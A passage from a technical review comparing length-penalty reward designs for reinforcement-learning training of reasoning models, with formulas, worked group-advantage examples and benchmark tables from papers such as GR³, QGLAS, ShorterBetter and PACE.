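Both length terms penalize only correct answers, yet accuracy fell by 5 to 12 points with one and barely fell with the other. A gate therefore doesn't guarantee that accuracy will hold. The two designs also differ in how they compare lengths, so we can't tell from the table how much the delay and the tolerance contributed.

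Yuan and colleagues tested those parts separately on the logic puzzles. The gate alone prevented the most severe early shortening. Adding either the tolerance or the accuracy switch made training steadier, and the full method reached the highest validation accuracy. Setting the tolerance to zero gave the shortest answers but lowered accuracy, while values from 100 to 300 tokens worked about equally well. Keeping the penalty on regardless of accuracy also shortened answers but lowered accuracy somewhat.

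The method also saves computing time during training, which a penalty in a later stage can't do. Compared with ordinary training, answers averaged over the whole run were 40% shorter on logic and 11% to 33% shorter on mathematics.

But the gate fails when the checker accepts a bad answer, because the length term then rewards shorter versions of that answer. Yuan and colleagues also warn against using Short-RL for dialogue or creative writing, where there may be no clear correct answer.

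### Graded scores

For such tasks, developers usually train on a graded score. The score can come from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, or from a judge model that checks the answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria. Length still needs some control. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), removing the length penalty from a rubric-based design made answers grow without limit, with no matching gain in correctness.

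With graded scores, a gate and a multiplier are no longer equivalent. A gate needs a threshold above which an answer counts as good enough to charge. A multiplier doesn't, because it scales the length pressure by quality. If q is the quality score and the reward is q·S, then

r − mean(r) = q·(S − mean(S)) + mean(S)·(q − mean(q)) − cov(q, S)

The last term, the covariance of quality and the length factor within the group, is the same for every answer. The first term contains the length pressure multiplied by the answer's quality q, so the pressure on an answer with a quality of 0.1 is a ninth of that on an answer with a quality of 0.9.

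Li and colleagues tested this difference in chat training. They turned GR³'s factor, S, into a penalty, S − 1, and applied it only to answers whose score exceeded a threshold. At every threshold they tried, the model earned a lower quality reward than under plain GRPO, and its answers became shorter than the original model's. The multiplier matched plain GRPO's reward while controlling length. They attribute the penalty's worse results to the abrupt change at the threshold.

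Such a change can do harm by giving a better answer a lower reward. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the answers are of average length. At α = 0.33 the penalty is about 0.25, so an answer with a quality of 0.49 gets a reward of 0.49, while one with a quality of 0.51 gets only 0.26. At the weight GR³ uses for chat, 0.00133, the drop is only about 0.001, although GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify it when the scores in a group are close. With a bonus above the threshold instead of a penalty, the reward would jump up at that point, so the experiment is evidence against gated penalties on graded scores more than against thresholds in general.

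Other systems use thresholds and multipliers together. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, because a weighted sum would let gains elsewhere make up for the failure. It also gives zero reward for repetition loops. A weighted sum could likewise let brevity make up for poor quality.

The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for transcribing document pages in which a length factor reduces the credit for content when the output is much too long or too short. Its designers add a separate penalty for long outputs but not for short ones. They found that subtracting a penalty for shortness could give an empty output a higher reward than an output containing half the page.

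### GR³'s results

Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B on mathematics and code, and Qwen3-8B on chat with scores from a reward model. Each cell gives the score and the average tokens per answer:

| Test | Before training | Plain GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4, 13,213 | 57.1, 11,079 | 60.1, 7,923 |
| MATH-500 | 92.1, 3,994 | 92.1, 5,006 | 94.0, 1,764 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 37.7, 11,496 | 42.4, 10,956 | 41.6, 7,504 |
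| MultiPL-E (code) | 69.7, 4,121 | 71.1, 4,794 | 70.9, 2,127 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (chat) | 77.2, 1,171 | 90.6, 2,343 | 92.8, 1,178 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 50.2, 778 | 53.5, 1,670 | 55.8, 765 |

GR³ matched or beat plain GRPO on mathematics and chat, scored less than a point lower on code, and used far fewer tokens on all three. In chat, plain GRPO roughly doubled answer length during training, while GR³ kept it about the same.

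The mathematics results support penalizing length only in correct answers, but they can't show that multiplication is better than a gate, because the two give the same reward on those tasks. They also depend on how GR³ measures length and on its removal of groups in which every answer gets the maximum reward. The chat results are better evidence for multiplication.

A heavy length penalty can lower accuracy even when it applies only to correct answers. In a series of runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a penalty weight of α = 0.33 gave 45.2% on AIME 2024 with 8,381 tokens per answer, compared with 39.6% and 13,054 tokens for plain GRPO. Raising α to 1 cut the length to 6,316 tokens but lowered accuracy to 34.9%. Lowering α to 0.1 gave 43.2% with 10,759 tokens.

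Length control can also lower quality on graded tasks. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports that training with rubric scores raised a model's score from 22.8 to 24.6 on CL-bench, a test of tasks that often need many reasoning steps. With a length penalty that began at 8,000 tokens and cut the reward to zero at 16,000, the model scored 20.9, lower than before training. Its reasoning averaged about 4,000 tokens, half the length at which the penalty began.

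### Negative rewards, format rewards and partial credit

Multiplication works as intended only if a wrong answer earns exactly zero. If it earns −1, as in *DAPO*, multiplying by a factor that falls with length brings the reward closer to zero as the answer gets longer, so the longest wrong answer is penalized least. With GR³'s factor at α = 0.33, the three wrong answers in the example would earn −0.92, −0.80 and −0.60, from shortest to longest. In a group of only these three, the longest, at 8,000 tokens, would get a GRPO advantage of +1.31.

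According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a method called AutoThink deliberately raises the reward for wrong answers as they get longer, to encourage fuller analysis of failures. But Yeo and colleagues' cosine reward also rose with the length of wrong answers, and their models learned to fill those answers with repetition.

An easy remedy is to score correctness as 1 and 0 before multiplying. This has no downside under GRPO, which treats the two scales alike. An additive gate doesn't have the problem. In Liu and colleagues' basic design, for instance, an ordinary wrong answer gets −0.5 at any length, and a correct one gains 0.5 if it stays within a target length.

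Format rewards cause the opposite error. Many recipes give a small reward, such as 0.1, for putting the answer in the required form. If the length factor multiplies the total reward, a well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.1·S(L), which is higher for shorter answers. In a group of only the three wrong answers, the advantages would be +1.12, +0.19 and −1.31. Making the format reward smaller wouldn't help much, because GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels its size. A designer can avoid this by multiplying only the correctness reward and adding the format reward afterwards. Short-RL's mathematics runs safely included a format reward because the length term was separate and its gate depended on correctness.

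Partial credit is harder to fix. Suppose a group has two answers, one with a quality of 0.6 and 1,000 tokens, the other with a quality of 0.8 and 4,000 tokens. The mean length is 2,500, so GR³'s factor at α = 0.33 gives

- 0.6 / (1 + 0.33·1,000/2,500) = 0.530
- 0.8 / (1 + 0.33·4,000/2,500) = 0.524

The shorter, worse answer gets the higher reward. GRPO then gives it an advantage of +1 and the better answer −1, even though their rewards barely differ. At these lengths, the short answer gets the higher reward whenever it has more than about 74% of the long one's quality. At GR³'s chat weight it would need more than 99.8%, so a small weight nearly prevents brevity from making up for lower quality. Multiplication itself only changes how much quality the shorter answer can lose and still get the higher reward, from a fixed amount to a fixed proportion.

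### Letting quality alone set the sign

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, argue that length should never decide whether training makes an answer more or less likely. Their method, QGLAS, computes every advantage from quality alone. It then adds a bonus to answers that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average positive-advantage answer, and leaves all other advantages unchanged.

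Each answer's bonus is its brevity score, h, multiplied by a strength shared across the group. An answer 10% shorter than the average gets h = 0.2, and one at least 50% shorter gets the maximum of 1. The strength ranges from 0.3 to 0.6 times the spread of quality scores in the group. It is highest when the better answers have nearly equal quality scores, so brevity counts most when favoring a shorter answer would lose little quality.

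In the two-answer example, only the answer with a quality of 0.8 has a positive advantage. That subset contains no shorter answer, so QGLAS adds nothing and training still favors the better answer.

Weng and colleagues applied GR³ at α = 0.3 to stored groups of answers and measured how often length reversed the sign of the advantage set by quality. It did so for 5.1% of answers scored by a reward model, 11.5% of those given an overall score by a language model, and 18.6% of those scored with a rubric. Converting the same scores to 0 or 1 cut the average reversal rate from 11.7% to 0.3%. That fits the equivalence proof, since multiplication causes far fewer reversals when wrong answers earn zero.

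They then trained Qwen3-4B on open-ended prompts. Training on quality alone raised its average score on three tests from 20.5 to 32.0, with 4,207 tokens per answer. With answers about 32% shorter, QGLAS scored 32.3 and GR³ scored 29.2. NVIDIA's GRLC scored 29.1. It adjusts every answer's reward for length and gives a bonus to the shortest answer if its quality is high enough. The Qwen results are averages over three training runs. The methods ranked in the same order in single runs with a larger model, GLM-4.7-Flash.

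Sign reversals explain only part of GR³'s deficit. When Weng and colleagues set the reversed advantages to zero and left the rest of GR³ unchanged, the retained share of the training gain rose from about 76% to 87%, compared with 102% for QGLAS. A version of QGLAS that reversed no signs but used a fixed bonus strength retained only 82%. Adjusting the strength to the group therefore seems to matter about as much as preventing sign reversals.

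The comparison is also somewhat indirect. The α of 0.3 is more than 200 times GR³'s own chat weight, and a smaller weight would flip fewer signs. But Weng and colleagues turned off division by the standard deviation. That division can make a tiny weight effective when quality scores are close, so a given weight doesn't have the same effect on length in the two papers. Within their own setup, QGLAS was better across the range of lengths where the methods overlapped. At α = 0.1, the lightest setting they tried, GR³ shortened answers by 17% and kept 94% of the gain, while a QGLAS run shortened them by 26% and kept 110%.

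QGLAS can still reward a short bad answer, because a positive advantage only means that an answer scored above its group's average. If all 16 answers to a prompt are poor, the shorter ones among those above the average can still receive a bonus. This can't happen with right-or-wrong rewards, since an all-wrong group has no positive advantages. But an all-correct group has none either, so QGLAS would not push a model to shorten its answers to questions it always solves, where shortening is safest.

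The method also assumes the quality score is sound. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, training on quality alone lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 53.0 to 40.1, and the model trained with QGLAS scored 39.0. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar limit in rubric-based training, where a variant whose answers were 42% shorter was no better at answering appropriately.

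## The case for comparing answers to the same question

A gate determines which answers lose reward for their length, but a designer still has to decide how long is too long, and no single token limit suits every question. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with limits of 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The lower limit hardly changed its accuracy on GSM8K (92.3% instead of 92.6%) but reduced it on AIME 2024 from 55.7% to 41.0%. Training under a fixed limit has a similar effect. With a hard cap of 8,000 tokens, Li and colleagues got 87.6% on MATH-500, about the same as with plain GRPO, but only 34.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 41.0% for plain GRPO.

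A subtler problem with a fixed penalty per token is that answers exceeding their group's average length by the same percentage lose more reward when that average is higher. GRPO and RLOO subtract the group's mean reward, which cancels any penalty shared by all the answers to a question, but the remaining differences still depend on the absolute number of tokens. An answer 10% longer than average has 100 extra tokens if the average is 1,000 and 1,000 extra tokens if the average is 10,000, so the second answer loses ten times as much reward.

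Comparing each answer with others to the same question removes this difference. The designer also doesn't have to guess a length budget in advance, and the standard changes as the model improves.

### Four yardsticks

Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, place each answer on a scale from the shortest in the group to the longest:

λ = 0.5 − (L − L_min)/(L_max − L_min)

Each answer gets a value λ, which ranges from +0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest. The length term is λ for a correct answer and the lower of λ and 0 for a wrong one. A short wrong answer therefore gets no bonus, but a wrong answer past the midpoint of the length range gets a penalty. If all the answers are the same length, the term is zero. The team multiplies the term by a weight and adds it to the correctness reward. They found that it slowed early training, so they switched it on only later.

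Arora and Zanette measure length in standard deviations from the mean and pass the result through a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

r = c·(1 − α·σ((L − mean)/std))

The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct answers. Length can reduce an answer's reward by at most α, so every correct answer earns more than every wrong one as long as α is below 1.

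GR³'s factor, 1/(1 + α·L/L̄), depends only on the ratio of an answer's length L to the group's mean length L̄, so an answer twice as long as the mean gets the same factor whether the mean is 500 tokens or 5,000.

Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, compare every answer with the shortest correct one:

r = α·c − β·|L − L*|

L* is the length of the shortest correct answer in the group, or the group's mean length if no answer is correct. β is set to 0.001 per token and α to 1 or 2.

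The six-answer group from the earlier sections looks quite different under the four rules. The Kimi column shows only the length term, before weighting, and the other columns show the whole reward:

| Answer | Tokens | Kimi k1.5 | Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | GR³, α = 0.33 | ShorterBetter, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 | +0.36 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 2 |
| Correct | 4,000 | +0.07 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0 |
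| Correct | 6,000 | −0.21 | 0.85 | 0.67 | −2 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | 8,000 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

Arora and Zanette's reward and GR³ give every wrong answer zero, so neither can reward a short wrong answer more than a long one. Kimi's term gives the two shorter wrong answers here the same value. But if the group contained only the three wrong answers, GRPO would give both shorter ones +0.71, the same as under the *ERR+* rule, because the 8,000-token answer pulls the mean below zero. Li and colleagues left Kimi's term out of their results because their run with it collapsed.

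### Aiming for the shortest correct answer

ShorterBetter is the only one of the four that ranks a short wrong answer above a correct one in this group. The 6,000-token correct answer loses 4 points for being 4,000 tokens from the target, twice the 2 points it gets for being correct. Under GRPO, its advantage is −0.27, while the wrong answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens get +0.14 each. At α = 2, any correct answer more than 2,000 tokens longer than the target scores below a wrong answer at the target length. At α = 1, the threshold is 1,000 tokens.

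Yi and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model wrote answers 62% shorter than before on mathematics, while its average accuracy rose by 7.1%. On tests unlike its training data, its answers shortened by about as much, and accuracy fell by about half a percent. They sampled only one answer per question, so the rise on AIME from 36.7% to 53.3% means five more correct answers out of 30. The average is more reliable, and nothing in it suggests that the model learned to guess.

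A likely reason is that the bad rankings don't last. Yi and colleagues limited answers to 5,000 or 6,000 tokens during training, and average lengths soon fell well below that. Once the answers to a question lie within 1,000 or 2,000 tokens of each other, correctness outweighs length again. The value of α also made little difference. With α = 1, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to mathematics questions became 78% shorter and accuracy rose by 2.5%. With α = 2, answers became 79% shorter and accuracy rose by 3.2%. The length penalties in the six-answer group are also so large that halving α changes the advantages only modestly.

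The rule for groups with no correct answer matters a great deal. With the mean as the target, the wrong answers of 1,000, 3,000 and 8,000 tokens get GRPO advantages of −0.27, +1.34 and −1.07. The middle one gets the highest advantage, so training doesn't consistently favor shorter wrong answers. Yi and colleagues then changed only this rule, so that the shortest answer became the target whenever all were wrong. The advantages for the same three answers would become +1.02, +0.34 and −1.36, the same values that the linear penalty gave. Training collapsed within 100 steps, even though correct answers still earned their full reward of 2.

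By contrast, removing the correctness reward while keeping the original targets did not cause a collapse. Accuracy fluctuated sharply, but training still worked to some extent because the target came from a correct answer whenever there was one. These are single runs with one model, but they are unusually direct evidence that favoring the shortest answer in all-wrong groups can ruin an otherwise sound run.

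The target also has a statistical weakness. The shortest correct answer in a group of eight may be a lucky guess, or may have skipped a step and still reached the right result. Yi and colleagues define the ideal target as the shortest correct answer that the model gives with at least a minimum probability, which would exclude flukes. A single sample can't establish that probability, so the practical version drops the condition.

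### Whose lengths enter the statistics

Kimi's range and GR³'s mean include wrong answers, so a wrong answer can change the reward of a correct one. Suppose the 8,000-token wrong answer in the example had looped until it reached 16,000 tokens. Under Kimi's rule, the reward for the same 6,000-token correct answer would rise from −0.21 to +0.17. The reward gap between the shortest and longest correct answers, which is the incentive to be brief, would shrink from 0.57 to 0.27. GR³ is less sensitive because one long answer changes the mean less than the maximum. Its reward for the same correct answer would rise from 0.67 to 0.73.

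Short wrong answers have the opposite effect on GR³. They lower the group's mean length, so correct answers are longer relative to it and lose more reward. On hard questions, where most answers are wrong, the mean length that correct answers are compared with depends largely on the length of the wrong ones.

Arora and Zanette avoid both effects by measuring only correct answers, but a hard question may have very few of these. With only one correct answer, there is no spread in length to divide by. With two, the lengths always lie one standard deviation either side of their mean, so lengths of 10,000 and 10,100 tokens earn the same two rewards as lengths of 5,000 and 15,000. Sampling more answers per question helps but takes more compute.

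### Centring the length term on zero

Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025), in *Learning When to Stop*, changed Kimi's term in two ways. They applied it only to correct answers, and they centred it:

length term = λ·(mean − L)/(max − min)

where λ is now a weight and all three statistics come from the correct answers. In the example, the correct answers get +0.5λ, 0 and −0.5λ. These always add up to zero, so a group's total reward equals its number of correct answers, and the only way to raise the total is to get more answers right. With a fixed price per token, a group could raise its total by becoming shorter and slightly less accurate.

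The uncentred rules already offer some of this protection. If every answer in a group became half as long, the scores under Kimi's rule, Arora and Zanette's rule and GR³ would stay the same. Centring also keeps the average value of a correct answer at 1. In the example, by contrast, Kimi's term adds an average of 0.07 to the correct answers because their average length (4,000 tokens) is below the midpoint of the group's range (4,500), and GR³ cuts their average reward to 0.76.

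Ning and colleagues admit that the centred penalty could still make the model give up accuracy for shorter answers. They don't explain why, but an example shows how it could happen. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a large group is split evenly between long attempts that succeed 80% of the time and short ones that succeed 73% of the time. The average reward is about 0.76 for a long attempt and 0.77 for a short one, so training shifts the model toward short ones. Once all the attempts are short, none earns a bonus for being short, and the average reward has fallen to 0.73. The group's total reward falls too, but GRPO and RLOO compare answers only within a group, so they don't penalize a drop from one group to the next.

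The same calculation limits how far a proof by Arora and Zanette applies. They show that the model that maximizes their reward would still be fully accurate, provided every question has a correct answer that the model could learn to give every time. This assumption rules out trade-offs that are common in real models, such as between a short method that works 73% of the time and a long one that works 80% of the time.

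Because accuracy had fallen, Ning and colleagues kept the penalty only for groups where every answer was correct. In mixed groups they reversed its sign, so longer correct answers earned more. They tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model they had trained to reason by feeding its internal state back into itself instead of writing words. On grade-school mathematics, its average reasoning length fell from 8 tokens to 3.8, and its accuracy went from 49.7% to 50.1%. In a second version, the average length fell from 10.3 tokens to 3.9, but accuracy dropped by 3.3 points.

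These runs can't show whether centring the penalty helps, because GRPO subtracts the mean anyway. In an all-correct group, centred and uncentred penalties therefore produce identical advantages. The runs do show how little the penalty's weight matters in such groups. Ning and colleagues set it to 0.0001, a thousandth of the weight on the reward for longer answers, and the model still cut its reasoning by more than half.

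### When the answers become alike

The main objection to these measures is that they penalize each extra token more as a model's answers become similar in length. Arora and Zanette divide by the standard deviation of the lengths, and Kimi's rule divides by their range. Both shrink as a model settles on one way of answering an easy question. In Arora and Zanette's formula, an extra token in an answer of average length lowers the reward by α/(4·std), so the penalty rises a hundredfold if the standard deviation falls from 1,000 tokens to 10.

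Take two groups of four correct answers, one evenly spaced from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens and the other from 1,000 to 1,030. The difference in reward between the shortest and the longest answer is:

| Yardstick | 1,000 to 4,000 tokens | 1,000 to 1,030 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 (before weighting) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| GR³, α = 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.006 |
| ShorterBetter | 3.00 | 0.03 |

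Under the first two rules, 30 extra tokens in the second group are penalized as much as 3,000 in the first. Li and colleagues argue that this penalizes length too heavily on easy questions and too lightly on hard ones, where a model's answers vary widely in length and the penalty per token is therefore small. They designed GR³ to divide by the mean instead, because the mean stays well above zero even when all the answers are about the same length.

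Their evidence comes from a comparison after 800 training steps. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens:

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 41.0%, 12,885 | 87.2%, 5,788 |
| Hard cap of 4,000 tokens | 32.5%, 3,419 | 86.5%, 1,438 |
| Arora and Zanette, weight 0.01 | 41.4%, 9,544 | 76.0%, 1,349 |
| Arora and Zanette, weight 0.2 | 41.3%, 10,412 | 60.5%, 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0%, 8,760 | 88.7%, 2,405 |

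With Arora and Zanette's reward, accuracy held up on the harder test but fell by 11 and 27 points on the easier one. Short answers alone can't explain the fall, because the hard cap produced answers of nearly the same average length on MATH-500 and accuracy fell by less than a point. Li and colleagues give an example of the failure in which the model was asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees. It wrote a single incorrect line and answered −2i. Reaching the correct answer, −2 + 7i, takes about one more line.

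This is strong evidence that the reward can shorten easy answers too much, but weaker evidence that the length denominator is the cause. The evidence comes from the designers of a rival method, who may not have run Arora and Zanette's method as intended. They describe it as taking the mean and standard deviation over the whole group, but Arora and Zanette use only the correct answers, as *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* confirms.

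Li and colleagues say all their experiments use the standard GRPO advantage, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Arora and Zanette, who use RLOO, warn against this division. When they added it as a test, length and accuracy both dropped sharply. Li and colleagues' two weights differ by a factor of twenty, but the answers on MATH-500 differ in length by only 6%, as one would expect if the division were cancelling the weight in groups where every answer is correct.

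Under GRPO, dividing by the mean length wouldn't help in those groups either. GRPO would scale GR³'s reward difference of just 0.006 up to advantages from +1.34 to −1.34, as large as those from the other rules. GR³ avoids this by discarding groups in which every answer earns the maximum reward. That filter may therefore contribute as much to GR³'s better score on MATH-500 as dividing by the mean length does.

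Arora and Zanette's own results are a fairer test of the method, since they trained without the division. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model about 100 steps of training at several penalty strengths:

| α | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6%, 1,346 | 92.7%, 3,340 | 53.7%, 11,725 |
| 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 | 92.1%, 2,824 | 51.3%, 10,893 |
| 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 | 88.3%, 1,978 | 53.3%, 9,209 |
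| 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 | 83.3%, 1,719 | 51.3%, 9,832 |

They present the pattern as a success, because the model learned to save the most tokens on the easiest questions. At α = 0.2, it used 82% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 21% fewer on AIME than with no penalty. But accuracy also fell most on the easiest questions, by 4.7 points on GSM8K compared with 0.4 on AIME. At α = 0.4, it fell by 11.3 and 2.4 points. AIME scores are noisy, but the GSM8K test is large enough for its decline to be real. The designers' own results therefore give the objection some support, at least for strong penalties. At α = 0.1, the model lost only 1.9 points on GSM8K while using 40% fewer tokens.

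Even these figures don't isolate the effect of dividing by the spread, because any correct-only penalty already falls mostly on easy questions. Arora and Zanette attribute the poor results at α = 0.4 to answers shortening faster than the model could adapt. The results of an independent reproduction are also less worrying. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 480 steps with Arora and Zanette's reward under RLOO, at strengths up to α = 1. At similar average lengths, accuracy was much the same as under two designs that don't divide by the spread, on both MATH-500 and AIME.

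A designer who accepts the objection can still compare answers within the group but change the denominator. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from GR³'s, introduces SWAP, which uses the median length of the correct answers. SWAP penalizes a correct answer only if it is longer than the median, in proportion to (L − median)/median. In the six-answer group, only the 6,000-token correct answer would be penalized. SWAP then divides the penalty among the reasoning steps, assigning most of it to those that do least to raise the probability of the right answer. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 83.4% to 86.5% on MATH-500 while its answers shrank from 4,777 tokens to 1,597. Those answers are only about 250 tokens longer than the ones that scored 76.0% in the GR³ comparison, although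 SWAP's separate reward for useful steps probably accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

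## The case for scaling the charge to difficulty

Comparing answers to the same question adapts the length standard to that question, but every question still gets the same penalty weight. A weight heavy enough to shorten answers to easy questions may discourage the long attempts that hard questions need. Some designs therefore vary the weight, or a target length, with the question's solve rate. Estimating this rate requires no extra sampling or checking, because GRPO already samples and checks a group of answers to each question.

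Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, provide some of the best evidence for the concern. They trained three Qwen3 base models with plain GRPO and again with Arora and Zanette's correct-only penalty. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens:

| Model | GSM8K, plain GRPO | GSM8K, with penalty | AIME 2024, plain GRPO | AIME 2024, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 90.9%, 722 | 91.3%, 405 | 25.8%, 9,618 | 22.1%, 6,715 |
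| 8B | 92.5%, 825 | 92.5%, 391 | 29.6%, 8,077 | 25.4%, 7,327 |
| 14B | 94.0%, 736 | 93.7%, 327 | 40.0%, 8,421 | 37.1%, 7,780 |

The penalty roughly halved the length of GSM8K answers with almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy on AIME fell by 3 to 4 points. Any one of the AIME drops could be noise, but they occurred at all three model sizes. In *PACE*, Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern within MATH-500. Under a uniform penalty, accuracy held up on questions solved more than 75% of the time and dropped sharply on the rest.

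The pattern isn't universal, though, since accuracy in Arora and Zanette's own runs fell more on GSM8K than on AIME.

Wu and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that extra tokens usually remain useful for longer on hard questions, so responses settle at a longer length. But this happens even when the penalty per token is the same for every question, so the argument doesn't show that hard questions need a lower penalty.

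A better argument is that GRPO distorts the length penalty. *The Overthinker's DIET* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation weakens the penalty where correctness varies most within the group and strengthens it where correctness varies least. If p is the solve rate, the division multiplies a small penalty weight by about 1/√(p(1 − p)). In a group of 16, this factor is 2 when half the answers are correct and 4.1 when only one is. A uniform penalty is therefore about twice as strong on a question the model nearly always fails as on one it solves half the time.

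If the weight is proportional to p, the factor becomes √(p/(1 − p)). This is 0.26 when one of 16 answers is correct, 1 when eight are and 3.9 when fifteen are, so the pressure now rises with the solve rate.

### Weights that follow the solve rate

The simplest version is the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), which Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Just Enough Thinking*:

r = c − β·L·max(p, 1/K)

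Here L is the length in tokens, K is the number of answers in the group and β is 10⁻⁷. The penalty applies to both correct and wrong answers.

PACE also penalizes every answer, but its weight is a curve that starts at zero:

r = c − (1 − cos(πp/2))·(L − L_min)/(L_max − L_min)

where L_min and L_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. The weight stays below 1 unless every answer is correct, so a wrong answer can never outrank a correct one.

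*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) uses a length penalty similar to *DAPO*'s. The penalty is zero up to 14,000 tokens, then falls linearly to −1 at the 16,000-token limit. For correct answers, it is multiplied by the solve rate. Wrong answers and answers that hit the limit get the full penalty.

The three designs give these weights in a group of 16, relative to the weight on a question the model always solves:

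| Share of answers correct | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALP, all answers | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| PACE, all answers | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Apriel-Reasoner, correct answers | – | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Apriel-Reasoner, wrong answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |

Xiang and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model, for 100 steps with ALP. On MATH-500, its average answer shrank from 2,326 tokens to 646, while accuracy went from 81% to 80%. On AIME 2024 and 2025 combined, the average fell from 3,906 tokens to 2,254, and accuracy rose from 22% to 24%. But the tests capped answers at 4,096 tokens, and the original model averaged close to that limit on AIME, so we can't tell from these results how much accuracy ALP loses on hard questions when a model has room to finish.

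After training with ALP, the model spent 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of questions as on the easiest 30%, up from 2.41 times before. But a public model trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty, which has no rule about difficulty, reached a ratio of 4.57.

Feng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with PACE. Across two AIME sets, MATH-500 and GSM8K, average accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.5% while average length fell from 7,431 tokens to 3,293. PACE also has the frozen original model write the first part of each training answer, so that the penalty doesn't remove the opening steps of the reasoning. This part is up to 512 tokens long at the start of training and is dropped after 100 steps.

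Removing PACE's solve-rate weight lowered accuracy from 52.7% to 42.5% on AIME 2024 and from 93.1% to 80.2% on MATH-500, at nearly the same lengths. Both losses are large, and they aren't concentrated on AIME, the harder test. A fixed weight also penalizes length when every answer in a group is wrong, which PACE's weight never does. The ablation therefore can't separate the benefit of easing the penalty gradually from the benefit of removing it in all-wrong groups.

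The Apriel-Reasoner experiment is a cleaner test because both versions penalize wrong answers equally. Pardinas and colleagues trained a 15-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, puzzles, instruction following and function calling. They used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits updates per answer instead of per token. One version had a fixed length penalty and the other scaled it for correct answers:

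| Test | Before training | Fixed penalty | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3%, 16,600 | 71.7%, 11,100 | 78.3%, 11,300 |
| GPQA (science) | 68.8%, 10,500 | 68.9%, 4,500 | 69.8%, 5,800 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 76.4%, 3,500 | 75.6%, 1,500 | 77.3%, 1,900 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 61.4%, 14,900 | 67.7%, 7,000 | 70.8%, 7,400 |

Scaling improved accuracy on all four tests and used somewhat more tokens, but it is less clear why accuracy improved. Pardinas and colleagues grouped the AIME questions by how often the fixed-penalty model solved them. On the six hardest, accuracy rose from 10% to 22% and answers got longer, which fits the idea that hard questions had needed longer answers.

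But those six questions account for only about 2.4 of the 6.6 points gained. Another 3.7 points come from four questions that the fixed-penalty model already solved 50% to 75% of the time, and correct answers to these questions got shorter, from 15,192 tokens to 12,320. Grouping questions by the fixed-penalty model's results also exaggerates the gain on its worst questions, because it scored low on some of them partly by chance.

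Like *DAPO*'s penalty, the scaled version can still favor shorter wrong answers, but only when some answers in the group exceed the length at which the penalty starts.

### What ALP's floor does

Because ALP's formula uses max(p, 1/K), it applies a small length penalty even when none of the model's K answers to a question is correct. With 16 answers, the penalty's weight is then one sixteenth of its weight on a question the model always solves. How much this small penalty affects training depends on how the trainer computes advantages.

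Xiang and colleagues don't give an advantage formula. They used the GRPO implementation in veRL, an open-source training library, which divides by the standard deviation by default. If they kept that default, the division cancels the factor of one sixteenth. Four wrong answers of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens would have rewards that differ by less than 0.00002, yet the shortest would get an advantage of about +1.2, close to the +1.34 in the earlier example with the same lengths. The model would then be under nearly the same pressure to shorten its answers to a question it can't solve as to one it always solves.

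The results suggest that the division was enabled. At β = 10⁻⁷, even a 16,000-token answer to an easy question receives a penalty of only 0.0016. Without the division, such a small penalty could hardly have halved the model's token use in 100 steps. In a second model, cutting β by a factor of ten lengthened answers by only 57% on MATH-500 and 9% on AIME.

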